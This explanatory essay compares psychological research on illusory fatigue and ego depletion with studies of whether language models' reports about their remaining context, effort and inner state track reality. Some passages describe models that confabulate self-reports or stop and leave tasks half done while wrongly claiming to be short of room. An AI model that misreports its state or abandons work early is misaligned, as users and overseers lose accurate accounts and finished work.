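# Illusory fatigue and whether a language model's reports about its effort and inner state are accurate

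## Actual state, believed state, report and performance

In social psychology, illusory fatigue describes people who believe they are more or less worn out than their effort would explain, and whose performance follows that belief. Joshua Clarkson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2010, in experiments that varied people's beliefs about their exhaustion separately from the effort they had made. Their work belongs to research on ego depletion, the proposed drop in self-control after people have already exerted it, as if the earlier effort had used up a limited resource.

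A person who says "I am exhausted" may have really lost capacity, or may be judging by the clock, the length of the meeting, or a colleague's remark that everyone looks tired. Either way, the words are the same and the person may slow down. The same doubt arises when a language model writes that it is running out of room in its context window and should wrap up. Some models do this with plenty of room left, a behavior that *Lost in Context* (2026) studies under the informal name "context anxiety".

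### The two-task experiment

Psychologists can't measure a person's supply of self-control directly, so they infer it from performance on two consecutive tasks. One group starts with a task that demands a lot of self-control, and a comparison group starts with one that demands little. Both groups then do the same unrelated second task. If self-control draws on a limited resource, the group with the harder first task should do worse on the second. If self-control is more like a mental program that needs starting up, that group should do better, because the first task will have started it.

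Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice ran the best-known version in *Ego Depletion* (1998). Their 67 students had skipped a meal, and the laboratory smelled of freshly baked chocolate chip cookies. The experimenter told some students to eat only radishes and others to eat only cookies and chocolates, then left each alone with both foods for about five minutes. A third group skipped this stage. All the students then tried to trace a geometric figure without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The researchers had chosen figures that no one could trace this way, and they timed how long each student kept trying.

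The radish eaters gave up after 8.35 minutes on average. Students who had eaten the sweets lasted 18.90 minutes, and those who had seen no food lasted 20.86. The radish group also rated themselves as more tired afterwards.

Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that resisting the cookies had used up a resource the puzzle also required. They controlled the instructions and timed how long participants kept working on the puzzle, but they did not measure the resource itself. "Actual depletion" in this literature therefore means only that the first task demanded a lot of self-control. The radish eaters also had good reason to think the first task was tiring, so persistence times alone cannot separate the effect of the effort from the effect of believing it was tiring.

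*A Schema-Activation Approach to Failure and Success in Self-Control* also criticizes the limited-resource theory, and later work that explains ego depletion by fatigue, for assuming a vague resource that some unknown process reduces. It cites two findings that such a resource does not easily explain. People show less self-control after taking the perspective of a fictional character who is exerting it, and after imagining that they exert it themselves, although they have not actually exerted any in either case. Large replications have since found little or no ego depletion, so the design of the 1998 study is sounder than its finding.

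### What a language model works with

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits it into seven tokens: two for the rarer word "Leiden", one for each of the other four words, and one for the full stop. *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is three or four characters, or about three quarters of a word.

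The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Instructions, earlier messages, attached documents and the answer in progress all take up space in it. Anthropic's newer Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and its other Claude models have 200,000. A user or a program can also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may still use for one task.

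A language model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Researchers use a probe, which is a simple measurement, to read a chosen property from the activations. They also use steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used probing and steering on small open models. They recorded the activations at the end of a question, before the model began its answer, and trained a probe to predict the answer's length. On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for guessing the typical length every time. When the task was to count down from a given number, which fixes the length in advance, the probe's error fell to 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the constant guess.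 For steering, they used a direction that a probe had found. Adding it to the activations made the answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

So the activations carry some information about how much writing lies ahead, but the experiment did not test whether the model could state it. Van Duijn and colleagues add two cautions about probes in general. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and a model may not use information that a probe can find. Steering helps with the second problem, since a change in behaviour shows that the steered pattern has some effect.

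A language model can mention tiredness because of how it is trained. Developers give it an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. People write that they are worn out after long days, that they need to stop, or that they will finish tomorrow. The model learns that such sentences often appear in long, difficult conversations, and it can produce them there whether or not anything in it is depleted. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the training data as a "playbook" for acting like something that can introspect. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes how hard it is to tell a model's self-reports from mimicry of patterns in its training text. A self-report that is false but sounds sincere is usually called confabulation.

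### What the "actual state" of a model can mean

For a model, "actual state" can refer to a count of tokens, to activations, or to the ability to do the task.

Token counts are the easiest to check. Every response from Anthropic's service includes a count of the tokens it used, and subtracting the total from the context window gives the number left. This is an advantage over the human experiments, in which researchers have never found the resource itself. Still, tokens are a poor measure of effort. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that output length is observable, but its relation to computation, waiting time or price depends on the set-up.

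The number of tokens a model has left also differs from the number it needs to finish its task. A model with 50,000 tokens left may need 5,000 or 500,000, and nobody knows which until the task is finished.

Activations are just as real, but far fewer people can check them. Geiping's running example is models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, known as experts. Anyone with full access to the computation can look up which expert ranked highest for a given word at a given layer, but nobody can tell from the text. In one of the models he uses, a blind guess would be right one time in 256. For commercial models, usually only the company has full access. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that most research of this kind therefore uses small models and narrow tasks, and that when developers study their own large models, outsiders cannot easily repeat the work.

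Ability has to be inferred from performance, and the inference can be wrong. A child may fail a test of understanding because the wording of a question confused her, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on the length of its answer. The length limit is especially relevant here because it can leave an answer unfinished, and an unfinished answer, unlike an incorrect one, is only weak evidence that the model could not have solved the problem.

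Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens in its context window grows, an effect it calls context rot. A model deep into a long conversation may therefore do worse than it did at the start, even with hundreds of thousands of tokens left. If it then writes that it is struggling, the statement could be true if it refers to the model's ability but false if it means the model is running out of room.

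### Four things to keep apart

Each case, human or model, involves the subject's actual state, its belief about that state, its report and its performance. For the students given radishes, the actual state was the demand of the first task, the report was their rating of tiredness, and the performance was how many minutes they spent on the puzzle. The rating was also the only measure of their belief.

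A model's "belief" here means information about its situation that it acts on. The word implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. Sometimes we can see where a belief comes from. Anthropic's service automatically tells two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, how large their context window is, and after each tool use it adds a note such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Other Claude models get no such notes, so they have only the conversation to judge from unless a user or a program gives them a figure.

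Models that aren't given a token count estimate their context use only roughly. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gave three models prompts of various lengths and asked each how many tokens its context held. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest to the true counts. For the longer prompts, the models repeatedly gave the same few figures, such as 9,800 or 10,400. Hints about the count improved the estimates, and helped more when they were close to the question. A low guess is the opposite of context anxiety, since a model that underestimates how much context it has used will overestimate how much remains.

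Reports can also diverge from performance. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models work through tasks with no budget notices. They then replayed each record step by step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all twenty pairings of a model with a type of task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. The correlation between task success and forecast accuracy was only about 0.35. On a multi-step search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 75.8 percent of the time, but its range contained the true amount in only 23.1 percent of the samples from successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, at 71.1 percent, but its range contained the true amount in 36.5 percent of such samples.

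We can't tell where a report comes from just by checking its accuracy. We need to know whether it tracks the state it describes, meaning that it changes when the state changes while everything else the reporter could go by stays fixed.

In an invented example, a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens. At the end of each of two conversations, someone asks it how many tokens are left. The conversations begin and end the same way, and neither includes a token counter. One has an extra 100,000 tokens of neutral filler in the middle, so the model has 50,000 tokens left in that conversation and 150,000 in the other.

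| Answer with 50,000 left | Answer with 150,000 left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "About 50,000" | "About 50,000" | Right once, by luck |
| "About 50,000" | "About 150,000" | Right both times, because it tracks |
| "Almost none" | "Almost none" | Wrong both times |

Someone who saw only the longer conversation could not tell whether the model's answer was lucky or tracked its state. Distinguishing the two requires the second conversation, in which the state is different. A report can also track the state and still be inaccurate, like a kitchen scale that always reads twenty grams light. If the model had answered 30,000 and 130,000, both answers would have been wrong, but they would still have changed with the state they described.

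Now suppose the software adds the same note, "50,000 tokens remaining", to both conversations. A model that repeats the note will be right in the longer conversation and wrong in the shorter one, where it has three times as much room as it believes. If it then rushes the job there and leaves half of it undone, the result resembles illusory fatigue. The actual state was fine, but the belief was mistaken, the report matched the belief, and the performance suffered.

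Tracking is close to Lindsey's criterion of grounding, which requires a model's description of its state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. His example of an accurate report that fails this test is a model describing itself as "a transformer-based language model", which it may do only because it was trained to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the criterion by altering a model's activations while keeping the visible text the same. Tracking does not depend on how the state reached the report, as stricter criteria for introspection do, so the model in the example could pass by being sensitive to the length of the text in front of it.

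Holding everything else fixed is hard even when researchers use a probe. When one model in the study by Merzouk and colleagues wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while it barely changed at comparable points elsewhere. As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison cannot show whether the activations reflected that more work was coming or the probe was reacting to the word "Wait".

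Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small models rate themselves from 0 to 9 on qualities such as happiness and focus, and compared the ratings with probes for the same qualities. Even in the cases with a clear positive link, the probe reading from before the question accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 14 percent for the reading taken just after the question, as the answer began. The question typically moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. The ratings therefore carried little information about the model's state before the question, and were more closely related to the state that the question had helped to produce.

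## Clarkson's experiments on perceived and actual depletion

Joshua Clarkson, Edward Hirt, Lile Jia and Marla Alexander ran the four experiments in *When Perception Is More Than Reality* (2010) to separate effort from the belief that one has made an effort, which the radish experiment could not do. They gave people a hard or an easy first task, then told them it was exhausting or refreshing, regardless of which task they had done. Clarkson, Hirt, Chapman and Jia used the same method in *The Impact of Illusory Fatigue on Executive Control* (2011), but with a test of working memory at the end.

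### How the experiments worked

The first task determined the participants' actual depletion. Demanding tasks in this field include holding back emotion during an upsetting film, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and learning a habit and then breaking it. The comparison group usually does a similar task that doesn't require restraint.

The next step was feedback about the task. *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource* (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016), a long review whose first author also led the radish study, gives the wording. Half of each group heard that the task would "mentally exhaust" their capacity for concentration and careful thought, and the other half heard that it would "energize and replenish" this capacity. Some people who had just done the easy task were therefore told it was exhausting, while some who had struggled through the hard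 one were told it was refreshing. For comparison, the researchers also looked at people who received no such feedback.

Everyone then did a second task. In the first two experiments of 2010, the researchers measured how long people persisted at a problem-solving task. The third experiment tested how well people controlled their attention, and the fourth examined how they responded to a persuasive message, which takes effort to think through. The variety is useful because a person who stops early on a puzzle may be unable to go on or may just want to leave.

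The 2011 study took this further by examining working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Tests of working memory typically ask people to remember some items while they do other mental work. Earlier research had suggested that depletion reduces working memory capacity, and Clarkson and his colleagues asked whether merely believing oneself depleted would reduce it too.

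### The crossover

Baumeister and Vohs describe which groups did well and which did badly but give no averages, so the table shows the direction of the results, not their size.

| First task | No feedback | Told that the task exhausts | Told that the task replenishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Better | Worse | Better |
| Hard | Worse | Better | Worse |

Without feedback, people who had done the hard task did worse than those who had done the easy one, which is the ordinary ego depletion effect.

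People who had done the easy task did worse if they had heard that it was exhausting, even though they had exerted little self-control.

Among people who had done the hard task, the same feedback had the opposite effect. Those who were told that the task was exhausting did about as well as fully rested people, while those who were told that it was replenishing did badly. According to Baumeister and Vohs, depleted people who were told they should be exhausted performed well in all four experiments of 2010 and again in the study of 2011. The same team ran all five, so their consistency is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

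Popular summaries tend to leave this crossover out. The blog post *Is the Cure to Feeling Burned Out Someone Telling You "You're Not Burned Out"?* describes a 2011 study in which scientists tired people out, showed them fake test results as proof that they were not burned out, and saw them do better afterwards. In the 2010 experiments, the tired people who received the encouraging message were the ones who did badly. If these results hold, a manager who followed the blog's advice and told an exhausted team that the morning's work had been refreshing could make the afternoon worse.

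The mistake is easy to make from the abstract, which the post reprints. According to the abstract, people had greater working memory capacity when their feedback "led to perceptions of low depletion", but it omits which feedback had that effect on whom. A reader naturally assumes that the reassuring message made people feel fresh and the discouraging one made them feel tired. The short description of this research on Hirt's Indiana University profile, *Edward Hirt*, has the same gap. According to the profile, perceptions drive the experience of mental depletion "over and above actual levels of depletion", but it doesn't mention that the same message could push those perceptions in either direction.

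### Interpreting a feeling and explaining it

Clarkson and his colleagues proposed that rested people used the feedback to interpret their state, while depleted people used it to explain their state.

Someone who has just finished the easy task might have no strong feeling about her mental energy, though perhaps she is slightly bored or her attention has wandered once or twice. If the experimenter tells her that the task exhausts the mind, she may take these vague sensations as signs of exhaustion, judge that she has little energy left, and do worse on the next task. Had the experimenter said that the task replenishes the mind, she could have dismissed the same sensations as unimportant and carried on.

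Someone who has finished the hard task already feels tired, but he may wonder why. If he hears that the task is exhausting, he attributes his tiredness to the task and treats it as little evidence of how much energy he has left. He then feels less depleted than he otherwise would, and does well. If he hears instead that the task is replenishing, his tiredness is harder to explain. He still feels drained after something that should have refreshed him, so he concludes that he must be badly depleted.

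This reasoning comes from older research on misattribution, in which people mistake the cause of a bodily feeling and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer ran the classic experiment in 1962. They told participants they were testing how an injection called "Suproxin" affected eyesight. Many participants received adrenaline, which makes the heart beat faster and the hands shake. The researchers warned some of them about the real effects, told others nothing, and gave a third group a false list of effects. Each participant then waited with an actor who behaved either very cheerfully or very angrily.

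Schachter and Singer expected people who had no good explanation for their racing hearts to look for one, and to be more likely to decide that they were happy or angry depending on the actor's mood. The actor should have had less influence on people who knew about the drug's effects, because they already had an explanation. The results tended in that direction, but more weakly than the study's fame suggests. In the cheerful condition, for example, people who received a placebo injection reported moods fairly close to those of people who received adrenaline without a warning.

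The depleted people who heard that the task was exhausting resemble the participants who knew about the adrenaline. Both groups knew of an outside cause for what they felt, so they had less reason to infer anything else from the feeling.

The rested people fit the older theory less well. Schachter and Singer held that a person needs some bodily arousal before an explanation can turn it into an emotion. By analogy, someone who feels no tiredness has nothing to interpret, so a remark about exhaustion should not affect her. Clarkson's account therefore needs an extra assumption, that even rested people have some faint, ambiguous feeling that a suggestion can shift in either direction. That is plausible for students sitting in a laboratory, but it makes the account more flexible than one would like. A rested person could equally have reasoned, "This task is supposed to exhaust people and I feel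 fine, so I must have plenty of energy." That would have improved her performance, so the account works only if she does not think this way. Asking people how tired they felt before giving them any feedback would help test the account, which implies that the message should switch from harming performance to improving it as initial tiredness rises.

### Baumeister and Vohs's objection

Baumeister and Vohs quote the distinction between interpreting and explaining and comment, "We remain confused." Their main objection is that the explanation does not match the findings. Clarkson and his colleagues concluded that depleted people can still control themselves well if they believe they have ample resources. But Baumeister and Vohs point out that in all four experiments, depleted people did badly after hearing that they had been replenished, and did well when they had every reason to think they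 were exhausted.

They add that the pattern conflicts with other research on beliefs. Job, Dweck and Walton (2010), in *Ego Depletion: Is It All in Your Head?*, found that people who thought of willpower as unlimited showed no drop in self-control after a depleting task. If believing that willpower is plentiful protects people, telling them that a task replenishes the mind should protect them too.

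Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a belief. Baumeister and Vohs classify people by what the experimenter told them. They therefore count a depleted person who heard "this task exhausts you" as believing that he was depleted, which makes his good performance a paradox. Clarkson and his colleagues classify people by how depleted they felt, and they concluded in 2010 that people who felt less depleted did better, whether the first task had been hard or easy. They count the same person as feeling less depleted because he had an explanation for his tiredness, so his good performance is what they expected.

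The 2011 study supports the second way of classifying people. It used a mediation analysis to test whether the feedback affected working memory by changing how depleted people felt. Perceived depletion did account for the effect, regardless of which first task people had done. According to the abstract, feeling less depleted went with greater working memory capacity. If depleted people had simply accepted the message they heard, this relation would have been reversed among them, because those told that the task was exhausting would have felt more depleted and done better.

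A mediation analysis cannot by itself show that feeling depleted changed people's performance. The researchers controlled which feedback each person received but not how depleted each person felt. The feedback may also have changed something else, such as confidence or mood, that affected both the ratings and the performance.

So the objection works against the simple claim that telling tired people they have plenty of energy makes them perform better. It is weaker against the claim that people perform better when they feel less depleted, because what the people who had done the hard task were told did not match how depleted they felt.

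### A second wind

Baumeister and Vohs suggest a different explanation for the surprising result among people who were depleted and also heard that they should be exhausted. These people received two signals of depletion, which may have prompted their bodies to release more stored glucose, a sugar that serves as fuel. Baumeister and Vohs compare this to the "second wind" of distance runners, who suddenly find that they can keep going. They say nobody can be confident of this explanation until someone measures blood glucose in such an experiment.

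The idea belongs to Baumeister and Vohs's revised version of the limited-resource theory. Original descriptions of ego depletion suggested that people run short of a resource. Baumeister and Vohs now accept that the body still has plenty of fuel after a few minutes of self-control. They borrow a proposal from Evans, Boggero and Segerstrom (2015), who adapted it from an explanation of muscle fatigue. It holds that a "central governor" in the brain limits effort long before fuel runs low. The governor can't measure the remaining fuel directly, so it estimates the amount from available cues, including the by-products of recent effort and the person's beliefs. Baumeister and Vohs compare it to someone who can't see the woodpile and judges the fire by counting the ashes.

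The table below compares the results with what three explanations would lead one to expect.

| First task and feedback | Result | People believe the feedback | People interpret or explain a feeling | Second wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, "exhausts" | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Easy, "replenishes" | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Hard, "exhausts" | Better | Worse | Better | Better |
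| Hard, "replenishes" | Worse | Better | Worse | Unclear |

The idea that people simply perform according to how depleted they believe they are predicts the wrong result for both groups given the hard task. A second wind explains why depleted people did well after hearing that they should be exhausted, and a single false signal of depletion could explain why rested people did badly. It is harder to explain why depleted people did badly after hearing that the task was replenishing. If the central governor uses every available cue, this news should have led it to release more energy. Elsewhere in their review, Baumeister and Vohs use the same reasoning to argue that rinsing the mouth with a sugar solution for five seconds and spitting it out restores self-control because the taste signals that more fuel is coming. They would have to explain why the governor responds to a taste of sugar but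 not to a direct statement from the experimenter.

It is also unclear why a stronger sign of shortage should make a cautious system exert more effort. Baumeister and Vohs describe experiments on severe depletion in which people did several demanding tasks in a row. Performance eventually fell, and encouraging beliefs stopped helping. They take this to mean that the governor responds more strongly to the by-products of effort as these build up. A double signal of depletion should then make it more cautious, unless a message from an experimenter works differently from actual accumulated effort.

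The ratings do not entirely rule out a second wind. A runner who gets a second wind feels better as well as running better, so people who released extra glucose might also have rated themselves as less depleted. Measuring blood glucose would help separate the two explanations. If depleted people who heard that the task was exhausting did well with no rise in glucose, Baumeister and Vohs's version would be hard to defend. Clarkson's version fits the existing results better, mainly because it explains the results of all four groups with reasoning that psychologists had already applied to other feelings.

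### Telling people about the task and telling them about themselves

The message in Clarkson's experiments described what the task does to people. Other researchers have given participants a message about their own resources, and the results look more like the simple slogan. In *The Perception of Available Resources Influences the After-Effect of Cognitive Control*, participants did an easy or a difficult task. Some then received a cue suggesting that their mental resources were still optimal, while the others received no information. All participants then did a second difficult task in one experiment and received painful electrical stimulation in the other. The researchers predicted that the cue would cancel the after-effects of the difficult task, and overall it did.

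This need not contradict the crossover. A tired person who is told "Your resources are still optimal" no longer has to judge his resources from his feelings. If he is told "This task replenishes people", he learns only how he ought to feel, and he can notice that he does not feel that way. However, the design included no cue that resources were low, so it could not test whether tired people would have done well after such a cue, as they did in Clarkson's experiments.

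An earlier study by Martijn and colleagues (2002), which Baumeister and Vohs describe, is harder to reconcile with Clarkson's account. People controlled their emotions and then squeezed a handgrip for as long as they could. Those who heard beforehand that controlling emotions improves physical performance did not show the usual drop, and even did better than the comparison group. This message was also good news about the effects of the task, so on Clarkson's account it should have left their tiredness unexplained and made them do worse. Perhaps people react differently to a prediction about their next performance than to a statement about their mental energy, or perhaps controlling emotions left them with little tiredness to explain. Either way, a small change in what people hear seems to matter a great deal, so encouraging a tired person won't always produce the crossover.

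### Motivation did not change

People who think they are exhausted might do worse simply because they stop trying. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed something like this for ego depletion as a whole in 2012. In their view, people who have used self-control become less willing to work at the next task and more interested in doing something pleasant.

Clarkson and his colleagues asked participants how motivated they were to do well on the second task. Baumeister and Vohs report that across three studies, neither the difficulty of the first task nor the feedback changed the answers. They count this among several findings against the motivational explanation.

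The result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Finding no difference in a rating is weak evidence that what it measures doesn't differ, and this rating is another self-report. The same experiments give reason to doubt that people can judge their own mental state, and someone who has begun to care less may still tell an experimenter that he wants to do well. Baumeister and Vohs describe a case in which such reports were clearly misleading. Boucher and Kofos (2012) reminded some depleted participants of money before the second task, and these participants reported putting in less effort than others but still performed well.

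The working memory study offers better evidence because it doesn't depend on asking people about their motivation. Someone who loses interest in a puzzle can stop, but a memory test has a fixed length and correct answers. Worse scores after a false message suggest that believing oneself depleted can interfere with thinking itself. Effort still affects memory scores to some extent, so the result leaves less room for a motivational explanation but doesn't rule it out.

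### Ratings of depletion as self-reports

In these experiments, the first task represents the actual state, the rating of depletion is the report, and the second task measures performance. As with the radish eaters, the ratings are the only evidence of what people believed. On the reading that the 2011 results favour, the ratings matched performance in all four combinations, with people who felt depleted doing worse than people who felt fresh.

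The ratings of perceived depletion were a poor guide to exertion. High ratings came from rested people who were told that the task was exhausting and from depleted people who were told that it was replenishing. A high rating predicted poor performance on the next task, but did not indicate whether the person had just done the hard task or the easy one. The rested people's fatigue was illusory because they had done only the easy task. The opposite illusion occurred in people who had exerted a great deal of self-control but felt fairly fresh because they had an explanation for their tiredness.

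Yet even among people who heard the same message, ratings depended on the first task, so people were not just repeating what the experimenter told them. Those told that the task was exhausting felt less depleted after the hard task than after the easy one, while those told that it was replenishing felt more depleted after the hard task. This dependence on the first task meets part of the requirement for tracking, but the message determined whether the ratings changed in the right direction.

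This sensitivity does not prove that people were detecting an inner loss of self-control, because they remembered the task they had just done and could have judged from memory that it was hard. The crossover also requires only that the hard task made people feel something. It could occur even if no resource had been used up, and it is doubtful that such a resource exists.

A language model that only copied a note about its remaining tokens would not show this pattern. Researchers can tell whether a report only copies the message or also reflects the real state only if they vary both. If Clarkson and his colleagues had studied only rested people, they would have concluded that people believe what they are told about their own exhaustion, whereas studying only depleted people might have led them to conclude that people do the reverse.

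## Large replications of ego depletion and studies of willpower beliefs

Clarkson's contrast between perceived and actual depletion depends on the assumption that a short period of hard self-control makes people worse at the next task. Much of the evidence for that assumption has since weakened, so it is unclear how much of the contrast still holds.

### From a medium effect to almost none

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the published research in a meta-analysis. It covered 83 studies and 198 separate tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average effect as d = 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At 0.62, a random person from the hard-task group would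 do worse than a random person from the easy-task group about two times in three, compared with one time in two if there were no effect.

Any bias in which studies get published also biases a meta-analysis of them. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough corrected for this and could no longer distinguish the ego depletion effect from zero. Baumeister and Vohs find a zero effect implausible because chance would then produce as many studies in which depletion improved performance, and journal editors would be keen to publish them. Their argument assumes that researchers report everything they try, but someone who expects depletion and finds the reverse may blame a bad session and try another measure. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, cite a survey in which depletion researchers admitted to selective reporting at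 an "alarming rate".

To avoid the problem, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same computerised procedure on 2,141 people and fixed the analysis in advance (*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 2016). In the easy version of the first task, people pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". In the hard version, they pressed it only if the "e" was not next to another vowel. The effect on the second task was d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the teams had predicted a substantial effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports a similar failure to find depletion in data from Many Labs 3, another large project.

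### Was the task hard in the right way?

Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, replied that the replication's hard version required no self-control. In the usual version, people spend several minutes crossing out every "e" on a page before getting the complicated rule, so they have to resist a habit they just formed. The replication skipped the first stage, which left "nothing to override". Participants also rated the task as very frustrating but not fatiguing. Dang's (2016) commentary, named after the replication, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, adds that the original hard version used text that was hard to read.

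In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) answered that people under time pressure still have to suppress an urge to respond to any "e" they see. They added that earlier researchers had used the task without the habit stage.

*Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* (2017) observes that no one in this exchange could cite independent evidence about which version of the task demands self-control. Lurquin and Miyake found that one team had used three-digit multiplication as the depleting task and another had used it as the easy comparison. When the main sign that a task depletes people is that they do worse afterwards, defenders of ego depletion can always blame a failed replication on the task.

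Kathleen Vohs, who had co-written the defence, then led a test designed to meet this objection, published as *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Depletion experts proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories judged which would work. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. Twenty laboratories used the letter task with its habit stage, followed by tracing puzzles like those the radish eaters had faced. The other sixteen had people write a story, with or without a ban on the letters A and N, and then estimate quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

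The team excluded nearly a third of the participants under rules set in advance. Among the rest, the effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

The effect on how long people persisted at puzzles was much smaller in 2021 than in 1998. In 1998, the radish eaters gave up more than ten minutes before the students who had eaten sweets. In 2021, people who had done the hard letter task gave up 27 seconds sooner than those who had not, after an average of more than 16 minutes. The researchers stopped everyone at 20 minutes, which may have hidden part of the difference, but probably not ten minutes of it. Mark Muraven, who co-wrote the radish study, and Edward Hirt, one of Clarkson's co-authors,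 both ran laboratories in the 2021 project. Muraven's laboratory estimated an effect of −0.02 and Hirt's estimated 0.20, but Hirt's estimate came from only 51 people and had an interval from −0.35 to 0.75.

In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) fairly object that the watermelon questions give points for answers that resemble other people's, whatever the true number of seeds, and that it is unclear why this should take self-control. But the effect in the twenty laboratories that used the puzzles instead was only 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. Englert and Bertrams also suggest that crossing out letters for fifteen minutes is so boring that it may have depleted the comparison group. That is possible, but earlier experimenters used the same kind of comparison and reported large effects.

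Other studies have found more support for the theory. A 2021 project by Junhua Dang and colleagues, listed by Miyake and Carruth, tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect of 0.10. In his blog essay *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister welcomes a 2025 multi-laboratory study, also led by Dang, that he says found a "pretty big" effect, though he gives no figure. A reader's comment below the essay quotes the psychologist Michael Inzlicht as saying that the new study induced depletion in a way closer to how laboratories usually produce fatigue. If so, the study is better evidence for the everyday idea that long, tiring work impairs people than for the idea that a few minutes of restraint do. Hagger and Chatzisarantis similarly believe that depletion is real and resembles mental fatigue, but they doubt that the short two-task experiment can show it.

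### Working hard without feeling tired

Vohs and colleagues also asked people about the first task and about their motivation for the second. The table compares the hard-task groups with the easy-task groups. A positive number in the last row means worse performance after the hard task.

| Measure | Difference (d) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effort and difficulty | 1.64 | 1.18 to 2.09 |
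| Reported frustration | 1.14 | 0.77 to 1.50 |
| Reported fatigue | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.41 |
| Reported motivation | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Drop in performance | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Participants knew they had worked hard but felt only slightly more tired, which is the reverse of illusory fatigue. Their reports may still have been quite accurate, because their performance hardly suffered either. A fatigue rating that doesn't rise with exertion is wrong only if the exertion actually impaired the person.

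It is unclear how common this gap is. *A Schema-Activation Approach to Failure and Success in Self-Control* cites some experiments in which performance fell without any rise in reported fatigue, but also notes that the 2010 meta-analysis found a link between self-control and fatigue overall. Baumeister and Vohs make the stronger claim that people usually cannot report the inner changes that come with depletion. This is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that low fatigue ratings show the 2016 task failed to deplete anyone. They call fatigue the closest thing to a reliable measure, but low ratings can't prove that people weren't depleted if the measure often misses depletion.

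The timing of a rating matters too. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, asked 187 people to rate their tiredness on a nine-point scale, first after an easy stage of the letter task that everyone completed, and again after a second stage that was hard for one group and easy for the other. The hard-task group's average rose by 0.96 points, from 3.50 to 4.46, while the easy-task group's rose by 0.38, from 4.29 to 4.67. The final ratings alone would have suggested that the hard task was no more tiring, because the hard-task group happened to be less tired before the second stage.

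Reported fatigue was also the only measure associated with a larger depletion effect in the 2021 test. People who said the hard task had tired them did worse on the second task, which Vohs and colleagues connect with Clarkson's findings. However, they collected the ratings after the second task, so someone who had just given up on a puzzle might have decided that the first task must have been exhausting. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers had not controlled how tired anyone felt.

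### What this leaves of Clarkson's result

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Clarkson's crossover. The large projects repeat only the two groups that received no feedback about whether a task exhausts or replenishes the mind, and they find almost no difference between those groups.

The finding that rested people did worse after hearing that their task was exhausting could therefore still be true, since it doesn't require any depletion. The results for people who had done the hard task are more doubtful. Clarkson's explanation is that they felt tired and looked for a reason, but the 2021 ratings suggest that standard tasks cause little tiredness. A defender could answer that opposite reactions cancel out in an average, with some people blaming the task for their tiredness and others blaming themselves. Testing that would require an experiment with feedback and far more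 people than the original studies had.

### Believing that willpower is unlimited

Job, Dweck and Walton asked people what they believed about willpower in general, such as whether people need to rest after strenuous mental activity. These beliefs are different from the ones Clarkson changed, which were about people's own present state, so someone can think that willpower runs out and still feel fresh.

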